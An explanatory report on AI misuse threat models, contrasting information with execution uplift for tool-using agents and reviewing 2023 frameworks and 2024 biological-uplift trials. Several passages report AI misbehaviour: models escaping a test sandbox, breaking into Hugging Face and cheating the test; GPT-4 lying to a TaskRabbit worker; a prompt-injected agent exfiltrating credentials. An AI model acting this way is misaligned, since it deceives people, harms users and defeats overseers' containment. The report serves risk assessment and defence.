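# Revising misuse threat models for AI agents with tool access

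## What a misuse threat model is and what tool access changes

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. A misuse threat model sets out how someone might do this: who the person is, what steps the harm requires, what stops them now, and how an AI system would change that. Threat modeling comes from cybersecurity and national security, where analysts map an adversary's possible routes before deciding what to defend. AI companies and government institutes have adopted it mainly for severe harms, such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure.

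In 2023 these threat models mostly described a person putting questions to a chatbot. The chatbot answered and the person did the rest. Developers have since built agents, which are AI models that pursue a goal over many steps, using the results of their actions to choose the next ones. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools. The tools might be a browser, a code environment, a computer's mouse and keyboard, or an email account. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools made for agents, recounts that safety work on language models had concentrated on harmful or inaccurate text. Once a model can act, the harms to consider grow with the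 range of actions it can take.

### The parts of a threat model

NIST's draft voluntary guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also supply a template. They advise developers to write "threat profiles" before training a model. Each profile names the threat actor, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, the model's relevance to each task, and the harm itself. The guidelines then advise developers to assess the risk of each profile, considering the tools the actor already has and the likelihood and impact of the harm. In sum, a threat model has six parts: an actor, a goal, a series of steps, a bottleneck, a baseline and a severity.

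The actor matters because the same assistance helps some people more than others. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) argues that developers' evaluations routinely leave the actor implicit, and proposes six attributes to specify beforehand: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the domain, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. In one of Zhang's examples, the developer Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. That report is alarming about states with some resources, but a developer can infer almost nothing from it about a lone novice, for whom it would need a different test.

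Threat models also distinguish actors by their goals. A criminal gang and a national intelligence service could both use software that finds security flaws automatically, but NIST advises treating them as two profiles because they would use it differently.

To list the steps of a cyberattack, analysts often start from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into fourteen tactics, from reconnaissance to the final damage. An attacker usually has to get through every step, and one step, the bottleneck, usually limits the whole attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, recommends finding the steps that present the most significant obstacles and directing safety resources there, so that the model does not make those steps easier.

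*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, illustrates the same idea with a gate and ladders. A harmful outcome lies behind the gate, and each actor arrives with part of a ladder already built from expertise, money, staff, materials and access. An AI system can add rungs. An explanation of uranium enrichment adds one, but the centrifuges are another, and most actors don't have them. The gate's height represents only how difficult the outcome is to achieve, not how bad it would be.

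Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance, speed, scale or severity of success that comes from using an AI system. It is measured against a baseline, which is what the attacker could do without that system, so the result depends on the baseline chosen. Early studies mostly used internet search as the baseline. NIST tells developers to count existing AI models among the alternatives, which makes each new model look less dangerous if its predecessor was nearly as good. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets an even stricter condition, that the model would "uniquely enable" some part of the route to catastrophe. The same model could pass under one of these standards and fail under another.

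Whether a threat model gets written depends on how severe the harm would be. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) covers only harm consequential enough to "significantly harm humanity". It does not set an exact threshold, and it excludes any harm that happens regularly.

Developers use a misuse threat model to choose which tests to run and which safeguards to build. If an attacker's bottleneck is finding flaws in software, developers test whether the AI can find them, and they might then train it to refuse certain requests or monitor certain outputs more closely. Without a threat model, they end up testing whatever is easy to test. Even careful researchers sometimes have to rely on the tests that are available. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built detailed models of nine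 kinds of cyberattack, including phishing, in which the main obstacle is fooling a person. They found no suitable benchmark for fooling people, so they extrapolated from two benchmarks of technical hacking, which they list among the limitations of their results.

### Information uplift and execution uplift

An AI system can give an attacker information uplift, by providing information while the attacker still does the work, or execution uplift, by carrying out steps in the attacker's place.

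Tax preparation is a harmless comparison. A tax guide explains which expenses a freelancer may deduct, but the freelancer still has to find the receipts, fill in the return and file it, and any mistakes in doing so are the freelancer's own. A tax preparer takes the box of receipts and hands back a return ready to sign. The guide and a good preparer both make the return more likely to be right, though neither can produce a receipt that the freelancer threw away. The preparer also saves the freelancer a weekend of work, which is a convenience for one return a year but decides whether the job is possible for somebody responsible for forty.

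The two kinds of uplift differ by degree. At one end, a model gives advice. Next, it writes a component, such as a program or a finished letter, which the user then runs or sends. This already replaces the user's labour, and any chatbot can do it without tools. Further along, a model with a code environment runs a step itself. At the far end, it coordinates many steps, deciding what to do next and when to give up on an approach, while the user checks in occasionally or not at all.

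Some frameworks already grade models along such a scale. In the Frontier Model Forum's table of Microsoft's cyber tiers, the first tier is a model that helps gather public information but cannot meaningfully plan an attack. The next is a model that partly automates separate tasks, such as identifying targets and planning, "but not execution". *From Thinker to Society* (2026), a review of agent security, makes a sharper division between systems that only generate malicious text and systems that complete the whole sequence from gathering information to delivering the attack. A chatbot that writes an entire working program on request fits awkwardly in the first group.

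Tool access mainly adds a feedback loop between a model's actions and their results. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system partly by its use of "action outcomes to inform subsequent decisions". Someone who gets code from a chatbot has to copy it out, run it, notice that it failed, and paste the error message back, perhaps dozens of times, which takes both skill and patience. An agent can run the code, read the error and try again without that person's involvement.

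Tool access also affects how well safeguards work. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that refuses to describe malicious software but will run a command that downloads and starts it. A developer who checked only the agent's words would think it safe. In *Regulating AI Agents*, a legal study of the European Union's AI Act, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out that content filters and refusals work best when misuse is a single harmful request, and much less well when the harm emerges over a long sequence of actions. Each action in such a sequence, such as browsing a company's staff page or writing a script, may look ordinary.

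### An invented attack in five steps

The following calculation shows why execution uplift can matter more than it first appears to. The attack and all the numbers are invented.

Suppose an attack has five independent steps and the attacker must succeed at all of them. Working alone, the attacker has a 0.5 chance at each step, so the chance of completing all five is 0.5^5, or about 0.031. An attempt takes 100 hours of the attacker's labour.

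If a chatbot's advice raises the attacker's chance of success on two of the steps to 0.8, the overall chance becomes 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.08. The attacker still carries out every step, so an attempt still takes 100 hours.

In the final case, the attacker has an agent that performs four of the five steps, with a 0.7 chance of success at each. The attacker does the fifth, with a 0.5 chance. The overall chance of success is about 0.12, which is only about 1.5 times the chance with advice, but the attacker now spends 10 hours on an attempt.

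| | Chance per attempt | Attacker's hours per attempt | Attempts per 1,000 hours | Expected successes per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.031 | 100 | 10 | 0.3 |
| With advice | 0.08 | 100 | 10 | 0.8 |
| With an agent | 0.12 | 10 | 100 | 12 |

Using the agent multiplies expected successes by about 38 compared with working alone. Each attempt is 3.8 times as likely to succeed, and there are 10 times as many attempts, so most of the gain comes from the additional attempts.

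An agent no better than the attacker, with a 0.5 chance of success at each of its four steps, would still yield about 3.1 successes per 1,000 hours, nearly four times as many as good advice. A less skilled agent would match the advice at roughly 0.36 per step, and its chance would have to fall to about 0.28 before the attacker did as well working alone. If a test compared an agent between 0.28 and 0.5 with a person on a single attempt, it would correctly find the agent worse at every step, but a developer would be wrong to conclude that the agent offered no uplift.

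The agent also narrows the gap between strong and weak attackers. Suppose a second, weaker attacker has a 0.2 chance of success at each step. Alone, this attacker succeeds about once in 3,000 attempts, roughly a hundred times less often than the first. If the agent does four of the steps, the weaker attacker's chance rises to 0.048, and the first attacker is only two and a half times as likely to succeed. Sandberg and Nelson, in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), reached a related conclusion from a mathematical model of biological risk. When a release requires many steps, it is more likely to come from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of necessary steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source. An agent that reliably performs some of the steps has much the same effect as removing them.

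Murray and colleagues' study is the real counterpart of this toy. They compute the expected annual harm from each kind of attack as a product of four factors:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each tactic in the attack, though they drop the assumption that tactics are independent and condition each one on the one before. They define "efficacy uplift" as the ratio of the chance of success with AI to the chance without it, and "volume uplift" as the same ratio for the total number of attempts. In the invented attack, efficacy uplift would be 3.8 and volume uplift would be 10.

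Their results give less support to the invented example's conclusion. With the AI of autumn 2025, estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, but no single factor drove the increase across them, and the number of attempts per attacker was not the largest contributor in any. The reasons given, which are sensible but left out of the invented example, are that more attempts bring more risk of detection and that attackers lack the infrastructure to run so many.

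The evidence is thin, however. Nine human experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. To compare all nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different security experts, and one human expert checked the output for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, which include attempts per attacker, were often lower, by as much as 70%. The method may well therefore understate attempts per attacker, the factor at issue here. The models the study measured are also now more than a year old.

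On the other side, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) observes that attackers have historically relied on generic schemes such as ransomware because tailoring an attack to each victim was too expensive. If an agent can read a victim's documents and work out what is valuable, tailoring becomes cheaper, and attackers no longer have to choose between many crude attacks and a few careful ones. This is a forecast based on how agents work, not a measurement, but it describes the same mechanism as the drop from 100 hours to 10.

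### Where the arithmetic fails

The factor of ten depends on the attacker being able to try again. Some attacks allow only one try, because the first attempt exposes the attacker or uses up something irreplaceable. For these attacks, the chance of success per attempt (0.08 with advice, 0.12 with the agent) matters far more than the labour saved. A threat model concerned mainly with a single catastrophic act should therefore give more weight to the agent's reliability than to saving labour.

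Scarce targets have a similar effect. Suppose there are only twenty possible victims and the attacker can try each one once. Trying all twenty with an agent takes 200 hours of the attacker's time and yields an expected 2.4 successes, while doing so with advice takes 2,000 hours and yields an expected 1.6. The agent saves the attacker 1,800 hours, but there are no more victims to try in that time, so it adds only 0.8 expected successes.

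Repeated attempts may also fail together. If the agent makes the same mistake every time, or if defenders learn from the first attempt and block the rest, a hundred attempts are much less likely to produce a success than a hundred independent ones. When each attempt has a 0.12 chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one success in a hundred is close to certain. In the extreme case where all the attempts succeed or fail together, the chance of any success is still 0.12.

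Software cannot perform some steps of an attack. Suppose the fifth step in the invented attack is laboratory work that takes 60 of the 100 hours. The agent cuts the other 40 hours to 4, so an attempt now takes 64 hours, and 1,000 hours yield about 1.9 successes instead of 12. If the laboratory step also had a success rate of 0.05 instead of 0.5, the overall chance of success could not exceed 0.05, even if the agent did every other step perfectly. NIST notes that a model helps with only some tasks in a harmful chain, and that existing controls on physical materials may do substantially more to determine the real risk.

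Two biological results reported by CSIS fit this pattern. In one study, people without expertise who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to mid-2025 models had no significant effect on completing a multi-stage task. The studies had different participants and tasks, so they cannot show that the physical steps caused the difference in results, but the difference is what one would expect if those steps were the bottleneck. The invented example is closest to reality for cyberattacks, which can take place entirely online.

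### Hijacked agents and harm without an attacker

Authors disagree on how much the word misuse covers. Gardhouse and colleagues count two kinds, in which malicious people either deploy their own agents or hijack someone else's. As an example of hijacking, they cite a case in which instructions hidden in a website led Google's Antigravity agent to collect a user's credentials and code and send them out. *How are AI agents used?* also counts as misuse the cases in which criminals manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency.

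There are good reasons to treat hijacking separately from misuse proper, in which the attacker directs the agent and the developer has to recognise a malicious user. In a hijacking, the agent's user is the victim, so refusing their requests or closing their account would punish the wrong person. Useful defences include training the agent to disregard instructions planted in web pages and emails, giving it fewer permissions, and having it ask a human before doing anything consequential. The baseline also differs, because it is what an intruder could have done to the victim without an agent to subvert. Hijacking also has its own large literature. Truong-Le and colleagues reviewed 98 sources and distinguished 284 attacks on agents.

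NIST divides the subject along the same line. In its notice on agent security, it invites comments on agents that attackers mislead through hostile data, models with planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that pursue the wrong objectives. It asks people not to comment on the use of agents for cyberattacks and refers them to the misuse guidelines instead.

An uncompromised model with the wrong objective is a further case, because it can cause harm that no one intended. Google DeepMind classifies risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent, so it separates misuse from misalignment, where the problem is the AI system's own aims, and from mistakes. An incident that OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, shows how far harm can go without a malicious user. Models undergoing an internal test of their hacking ability found a way out of their isolated environment. According to OpenAI's preliminary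 account, they exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, gained internet access, moved from system to system, and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. There they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

The actions in the OpenAI incident resemble those in a cyber threat model, and one capability test could inform a developer about both misuse and misalignment. CSIS notes that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, because it may obediently help a malicious user. But the two dangers require different safeguards. Identity checks, refusals and account bans are meant to stop a malicious user. The OpenAI incident involved no such user, and the safeguard that failed was the isolation of the test environment.

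## The threat models of 2023, written for systems that answer questions

Three documents from 2023 set the pattern for how AI developers described misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* came out in March with the language model GPT-4 and describes the tests and safeguards behind its release. In September Anthropic (2023) adopted version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a commitment to strengthen its safeguards as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out a similar scheme in December. All three describe misuse largely in terms of what a model could tell someone, above all someone seeking a biological or chemical weapon. They also discuss models that take actions, mostly under other headings.

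### Danger measured against a search engine

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts to probe it for dangerous behaviour (red teaming). For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, OpenAI wanted to know whether the model could "provide the necessary information to proliferators". OpenAI called information only one "ingredient" of an attack, because an attacker would also need materials and laboratory equipment, which export controls and licences make hard to get. GPT-4 alone was therefore not enough, but it could change what an attacker knew, "especially in comparison to traditional search tools".

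The red teamers compared GPT-4 with search engines by putting a set of questions to both. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that a key driver of risk was the model's ability to find obscure public information and explain it to non-experts. It expected the information to be most useful to people and groups that had no state behind them and could not get a formal education in science.

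The comparison was made by experts, so it is weak evidence about novices. OpenAI does not give the number of questions or the average time saved, and it had chosen its red teamers for their experience, so they could often recognise a wrong answer. According to the same section, GPT-4's answers were often vague or mistaken, longer answers had more errors, and the errors often looked persuasive. A novice might have built on a mistake that an expert would have discarded. But a novice also has more to look up, so the saving could have been larger. The comparison doesn't show which effect was stronger.

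Anthropic's policy covered only catastrophes, meaning events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels. An ASL-2 model, such as Anthropic's own Claude 2, might give dangerous information, but either too unreliably to be useful or "not in a way that significantly elevates risk compared to existing sources" such as search engines. Access to an ASL-3 model "would substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm", compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic deliberately left other companies' language models out of this baseline, because otherwise each developer could have excused a dangerous model by pointing to another company's. In later guidelines, NIST tells developers to include existing models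 in the baseline.

Anthropic's policy assumed a broader range of attackers than the system card, which assumed an untrained individual. Anthropic expected the risk to rise first from "non-state attackers", including hacker groups, terrorist groups and industrial spies, and excluded only the ten or so groups with the resources of a state. A textbook is an odd baseline for a hacker group, which may need no instruction and may mainly lack time.

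Anthropic's definition of ASL-3 was broad enough to cover an agent that did an attacker's work. The increase in risk could come from "proliferating capabilities, lowering costs, or enabling new methods of attack", and an agent that did the work cheaply would lower costs. But to release an ASL-3 model, Anthropic required that expert red teamers "fail to elicit information" accurate and detailed enough to enable a catastrophe. Under a literal reading, an agent could pass that test while saving an attacker months of labour, provided that it disclosed nothing new.

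The December framework has the same starting point. A model is at the lowest level of OpenAI's scale for CBRN weapons if its information has "comparable utility to existing resources (e.g., textbooks, search engines)". Above that, a model ranks higher mainly if it can help people with less training.

### Where the documents put execution

OpenAI graded each category of risk from Low to Critical and committed to releasing only models that scored Medium or below once safeguards were in place. The table gives shortened definitions for three of the four categories and omits persuasion, which OpenAI later stopped tracking.

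| Level | CBRN weapons | Cybersecurity | Model autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Information of "comparable utility" to textbooks and search engines | Helps only with "non-programming uses" and cannot execute parts of an operation | Takes "discrete actions if explicitly instructed" |
| Medium | "Increases ability for existing experts" to create a known threat | Saves skilled people time (for example, ">2x time saved") on key tasks | Completes "a diverse set of chained actions" and acquires resources, or does well-specified coding tasks |
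| High | Enables anyone "with basic training in a relevant field" to create a threat, or an expert to develop a new one | Executes operations end to end from a detailed strategy, or develops high-value exploits, "without human intervention" | Does machine-learning work that is a significant step towards self-improvement |
| Critical | Enables anyone to create a known threat, enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the full production cycle when "connected to tools and equipment" | Devises and executes new attacks "given only a high level desired goal", or develops exploits for all software | Survives and replicates "in the wild", steals its own weights, or does AI research fully autonomously |

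In the weapons column, a model that does the work itself appears only at the Critical level. It is one of three ways to reach that level, and the model must complete the whole cycle without human intervention.

In the cybersecurity column, by contrast, what the model can carry out matters at every level. OpenAI's stated reason was that "the execution of a cyberattack is a scarce skill", which people generally learn from experience. It left the discovery of vulnerabilities out of the lowest threshold because, it argued, the harm comes from building and using an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. So by the end of 2023, OpenAI had already named skill in carrying out attacks, rather than information, as the bottleneck in its cyber threat model.

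However, the gap between Medium and High is wide. In the previous section's invented attack, the agent saves far more labour than the twofold saving in the Medium definition, but the attacker still does one of the five steps, so the agent does not operate end to end "without human intervention". Unless one of its four steps was developing a high-value exploit, the agent would be rated Medium, and OpenAI could have released it.

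Some readers objected to the thresholds immediately. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a December 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the structure but called the thresholds for High and Critical "way too high", arguing that a system might plausibly kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category. The post is about extinction, but a system that saves attackers labour by automating part of their work is a more ordinary case of the same problem.

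OpenAI began its discussion of autonomy by writing that it "enables actors to run scaled misuse" that adapts to changing conditions and evades attempts to shut it down. But the risk levels concern self-improvement, replication and escape. A model could be extremely useful to a criminal and still rate no higher than Medium, because the criminal doesn't need it to improve itself.

Anthropic separated misuse from "autonomy and replication" more firmly, naming them as two sources of catastrophe and saying that models could pose the second danger "even if no one deliberately intends to misuse them". Yet four of the five sample tasks in its autonomy appendix look like parts of an attack. These are setting up a counterfeit of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys, writing a program that spreads between poorly secured machines, hiding an unwanted behaviour in somebody else's model,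 and exploiting a flaw in a web service. The fifth is ordinary programming. Anthropic chose tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours, and a model that succeeded at half of them, with ten tries at each, would count as ASL-3. Classifying these tasks under autonomy did less harm than one might expect, because crossing either the misuse or the autonomy threshold would have triggered the same ASL-3 safeguards.

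The system card is arranged the same way. OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. The team let the model run code and delegate work to copies of itself, and tested whether it could replicate and acquire resources. The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person. In one exchange, the model asked a worker on the odd-job platform TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. OpenAI reported these results under "risky emergent behaviors", as evidence about whether a model might seek power, though the lie would have been just as useful to a fraudster.

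One demonstration in the card comes closer to testing execution uplift, because a person directed an agent through a task that an attacker might want done. A red teamer connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemical literature, modifying compounds and checking whether they were for sale. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the model found alternatives that could be bought, and OpenAI noted that the same procedure might work for a dangerous compound. But this was a single example, and nobody measured how long the red teamer would have taken with the same tools but without the model.

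### What models could do with tools

The emphasis on answers suited the models of the time. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, the METR team's fuller study, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave each 12 tasks. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made plausible plans and carried out many individual steps, but could not recover when something went wrong.

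One GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions trying to get a consenting student's university password by phishing. It researched a different person with the same name and wrote its email around that person's interests. Refusals don't explain the failure, because the overseers replaced each of the agent's ten refusals with a sentence of agreement and let it continue.

Agents also did poorly on more ordinary tasks. *WebArena*, a benchmark from the same year, tested them on working copies of everyday kinds of website, and the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the best GPT-4 agent on the benchmark had a success rate of 10.59%. That is well below the 0.28 per step at which the agent in the invented attack breaks even, though the comparison is loose because the benchmark's tasks are not steps in an attack. Laboratory work was a further obstacle for biological and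 chemical weapons.

The safeguards of 2023 also assumed that a model contributes to an attack by giving an answer, which the developer can withhold. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests, partly by having another copy of the model grade its replies, and reported that GPT-4 responded to disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. OpenAI also used automated classifiers to detect forbidden content, and could warn, suspend or ban users who kept asking for it. Anthropic likewise used refusal training and a classifier that checked both prompts and answers.

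Nine days after releasing GPT-4, OpenAI announced plugins, which connected ChatGPT to a browser, a code environment and outside services, and which needed a different kind of safeguard. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explains that "the only thing language models can do out-of-the-box is emit text", and that something else has to act on any instructions in the text. It warns that plugins could help people who would "defraud, mislead, or abuse others". Red teamers had found that, without safeguards, plugins could send fraudulent emails.

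OpenAI responded by restricting the tools. The browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, and the code environment had no access to the internet. These limits protected only OpenAI's product. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1* pointed out that other models, including ones with weaker refusal training, could use the same plugin infrastructure.

### Whether the early documents ignored agents

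Anthropic (2026) wrote that language models were "essentially chat interfaces" when it drafted its first policy. That is a fair description of most products at the time, but it makes the policy sound more naive than it was, because the early documents did consider agents. In 2023 Anthropic told its evaluators to judge a model by what it could do with scaffolding and tools. It also scheduled evaluations, including the autonomy tasks, after every fourfold increase in effective computing power and every three months.

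The misuse tests planned in the threat models of 2023 were largely designed without agents in mind. OpenAI's December framework includes a sample scorecard with placeholders for results. All three weapons tests on it measure whether people do better with GPT and a search engine than with a search engine alone. One of the four cybersecurity tests involves a model that can act. In that test, contestants in a hacking competition use a version of ChatGPT that can run commands. Most of the tests in which a model does things for itself, such as renting a server or completing freelance jobs, are listed under autonomy. The scorecard is only an illustration, so it is better evidence of what OpenAI expected to measure than of what it went on to do.

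Two other OpenAI documents from those months connected tools to misuse only loosely. In an October update for the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) listed tool use as a frontier risk beside weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication, but gave findings only for the other three. In December, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, named abuse as one of the dangers of agents. It also listed scalability among the benefits, because an agent "may allow a single user to take many more actions than they could otherwise", but attackers get that benefit too.

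Testing models' ability to act mainly through autonomy tasks could miss misuse risks, because a model can be useful to an attacker without being able to work alone. Anthropic told its evaluators not to clarify the task for the model, which makes sense if the worry is a model surviving on its own, but a real attacker would step in. In the phishing run that Kinniment and colleagues describe, a single correction about who the target was would have removed the first serious error, and OpenAI's red teamers had already found GPT-4 effective at drafting such messages once it had background on the target. An agent could therefore fail every autonomy task and still save an attacker a good deal of work. Kinniment and colleagues noted that the abilities they tested could also strengthen systems that people deploy deliberately to cause harm, and they warned that their results gave little assurance about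 the next generation of models.

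## The trials of early 2024 that compared chatbots with internet search

In the threat models of 2023, the danger was that a language model would give people information that a search engine would not. Researchers can test this by randomly splitting volunteers into two groups, giving one group the internet and the other the internet plus a language model, and asking both to plan the same attack. Judges then score the plans. Skilled volunteers are equally likely to land in either group, so with enough volunteers, a gap in the scores reflects what the model added.

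OpenAI's 2023 comparison of GPT-4 with search engines had no such control group. In January 2024, OpenAI and RAND, an American research institute, each published a trial that did. Both trials concerned biological weapons, and neither found a statistically significant difference between its groups. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, similar comparison with 527 non-experts, which found material uplift for radiological weapons.

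### The case for search as the baseline

By the end of 2023, several teams had shown that chatbots would disclose dangerous biological information. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) argued that this left open whether chatbots helped attackers more than the internet did, since plenty of such information was already online. Anyone planning an attack could use a search engine for free. Without a control group, a test could not separate the model's contribution from what the attacker could have looked up anyway.

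Both trials gave this argument some support. RAND's researchers searched the chat logs for the most troubling answers and found that these generally matched public material, much of it on government health websites. OpenAI's participants found detailed protocols for dangerous agents online more easily than the company had expected.

Search was also a useful baseline because it changed little from one model to the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that many small increases in risk, each acceptable when compared with existing technology, could add up to a large one. If developers compare every model with search, each result includes the increases from earlier models. But keeping AI out of the baseline was already hard, and this later became a serious objection to using search. OpenAI had to tell its control group that using the AI features in Google Search would disqualify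 them.

### RAND's planning exercise

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had researchers play malicious non-state groups. They divided the researchers into 12 "red cells" of three people and gave each cell one of four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet and two also had a language model, either model A or model B. RAND did not name the models, which both dated from summer 2023. The cells had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write an operational plan.

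Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), discussing their disagreements before settling on final scores. RAND then took the geometric mean of the biological and operational scores, which penalises a plan that is strong in only one area. A plan with a 9 for operations and a 1 for biology would get 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5.

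| | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| Scenario 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

On average, cells with a model scored 0.22 points lower than cells without one, a difference well within the range of chance (p = 0.64). No plan reached 7, the score needed for a satisfactory rating.

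Results from three additional cells, all with a model, suggested that the people mattered more than the model. Members of two cells had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last among all 15. The third cell, whose members were skilled at getting around a model's refusals, had the highest score, 5.24, but RAND attributed this to diligent reading of the scientific literature. That score is somewhat inflated because only four judges scored the plan and it skipped the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

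RAND's trial had no inexperienced cell that used only the internet, so it can't show whether a model helps novices, the group OpenAI had worried about most in 2023. RAND also tested the models with their safeguards on. Model A refused many detailed questions, and most of its users fell back on Google. One cell said the model "just saves time".

### OpenAI's trial with experts and students

OpenAI's trial had more participants but gave them much less time. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Participants worked alone, in supervised sessions of up to five hours, on five research tasks that covered the stages from choosing a biological agent to releasing it. Each task involved a different agent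 so that nobody would end up with a complete set of instructions.

A specialist who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10 on accuracy, completeness and innovation, and a second expert confirmed the scores. With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness rose by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

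These results don't show that the model helped experts more than novices, because the experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the ordinary version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its refusals. They were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

GPT-4 did not make either group faster. Each task in the trial took only 20 to 30 minutes, which left very little time to save, so the result does not necessarily contradict the 2023 red teamers' reports of saving several hours.

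The scoring also gave participants who missed an early step no credit for later ones, since a real attempt would have failed at that point. Walsh (2024) objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that somebody who made one early mistake could score about the same as somebody who got nothing right. If GPT-4 helped mainly with the later steps, this scoring would have hidden some of its effect.

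### Why a non-significant difference can still be a difference

RAND's p-value of 0.64 means that if the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap of 0.22 or more about 64% of the time. So the trial gives no reason to believe that the models had an effect. It is also not good evidence that they had none, because it could have detected only a large effect. Mouton and colleagues estimate that they could have detected a difference of about one point, and that they would have needed ten times as many cells to detect one of 0.22.

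A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the models' effect. The models might therefore have made the plans considerably worse or raised the average score by more than a fifth. If they had really added half a point, a trial of this size would have failed to detect the effect more than four times out of five.

Mouton and colleagues say that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". They also make the much stronger claim that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of the time. The better evidence for that claim is that every plan was poor and the chat logs contained little of use.

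The OpenAI trial has a different problem, because its results did point towards uplift. The trial compared two groups of people on several measures and five tasks, and more comparisons produce more false positives. With ten independent comparisons at the usual 0.05 threshold, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant by luck. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of ten comparisons would have to reach 0.005. The company acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy.

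Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, rejected the correction and noted that each condition had only 25 people. He thought the result would probably have been significant with a larger sample. Some correction is normal when researchers make many comparisons, but it is poorly suited to a warning system. OpenAI itself noted that standard statistical methods are designed mainly to prevent false alarms, whereas in a test for danger, missing a real threat may do far more harm.

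GPT-4 without refusals probably helped the experts a little. It is unclear whether that help mattered, because nobody knew how many extra points of accuracy would make an attack more likely. OpenAI tried treating a score of 8 out of 10 as a level of concern. On almost every task, more participants reached that score with the model than without it, but again the differences were not statistically significant.

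### What the trials left out

Participants in both trials wrote plans but did not have to carry them out. Mouton and colleagues expected the laboratory work to be harder than the planning, and noted that only 36 of 209,706 recorded terrorist attacks over fifty years had used a biological weapon. OpenAI similarly reasoned that, since dangerous information was easy to find and yet bioterrorism was rare, the bottleneck was more likely to be access to a laboratory or expertise in using one. If so, the trials measured a step that rarely held attackers back.

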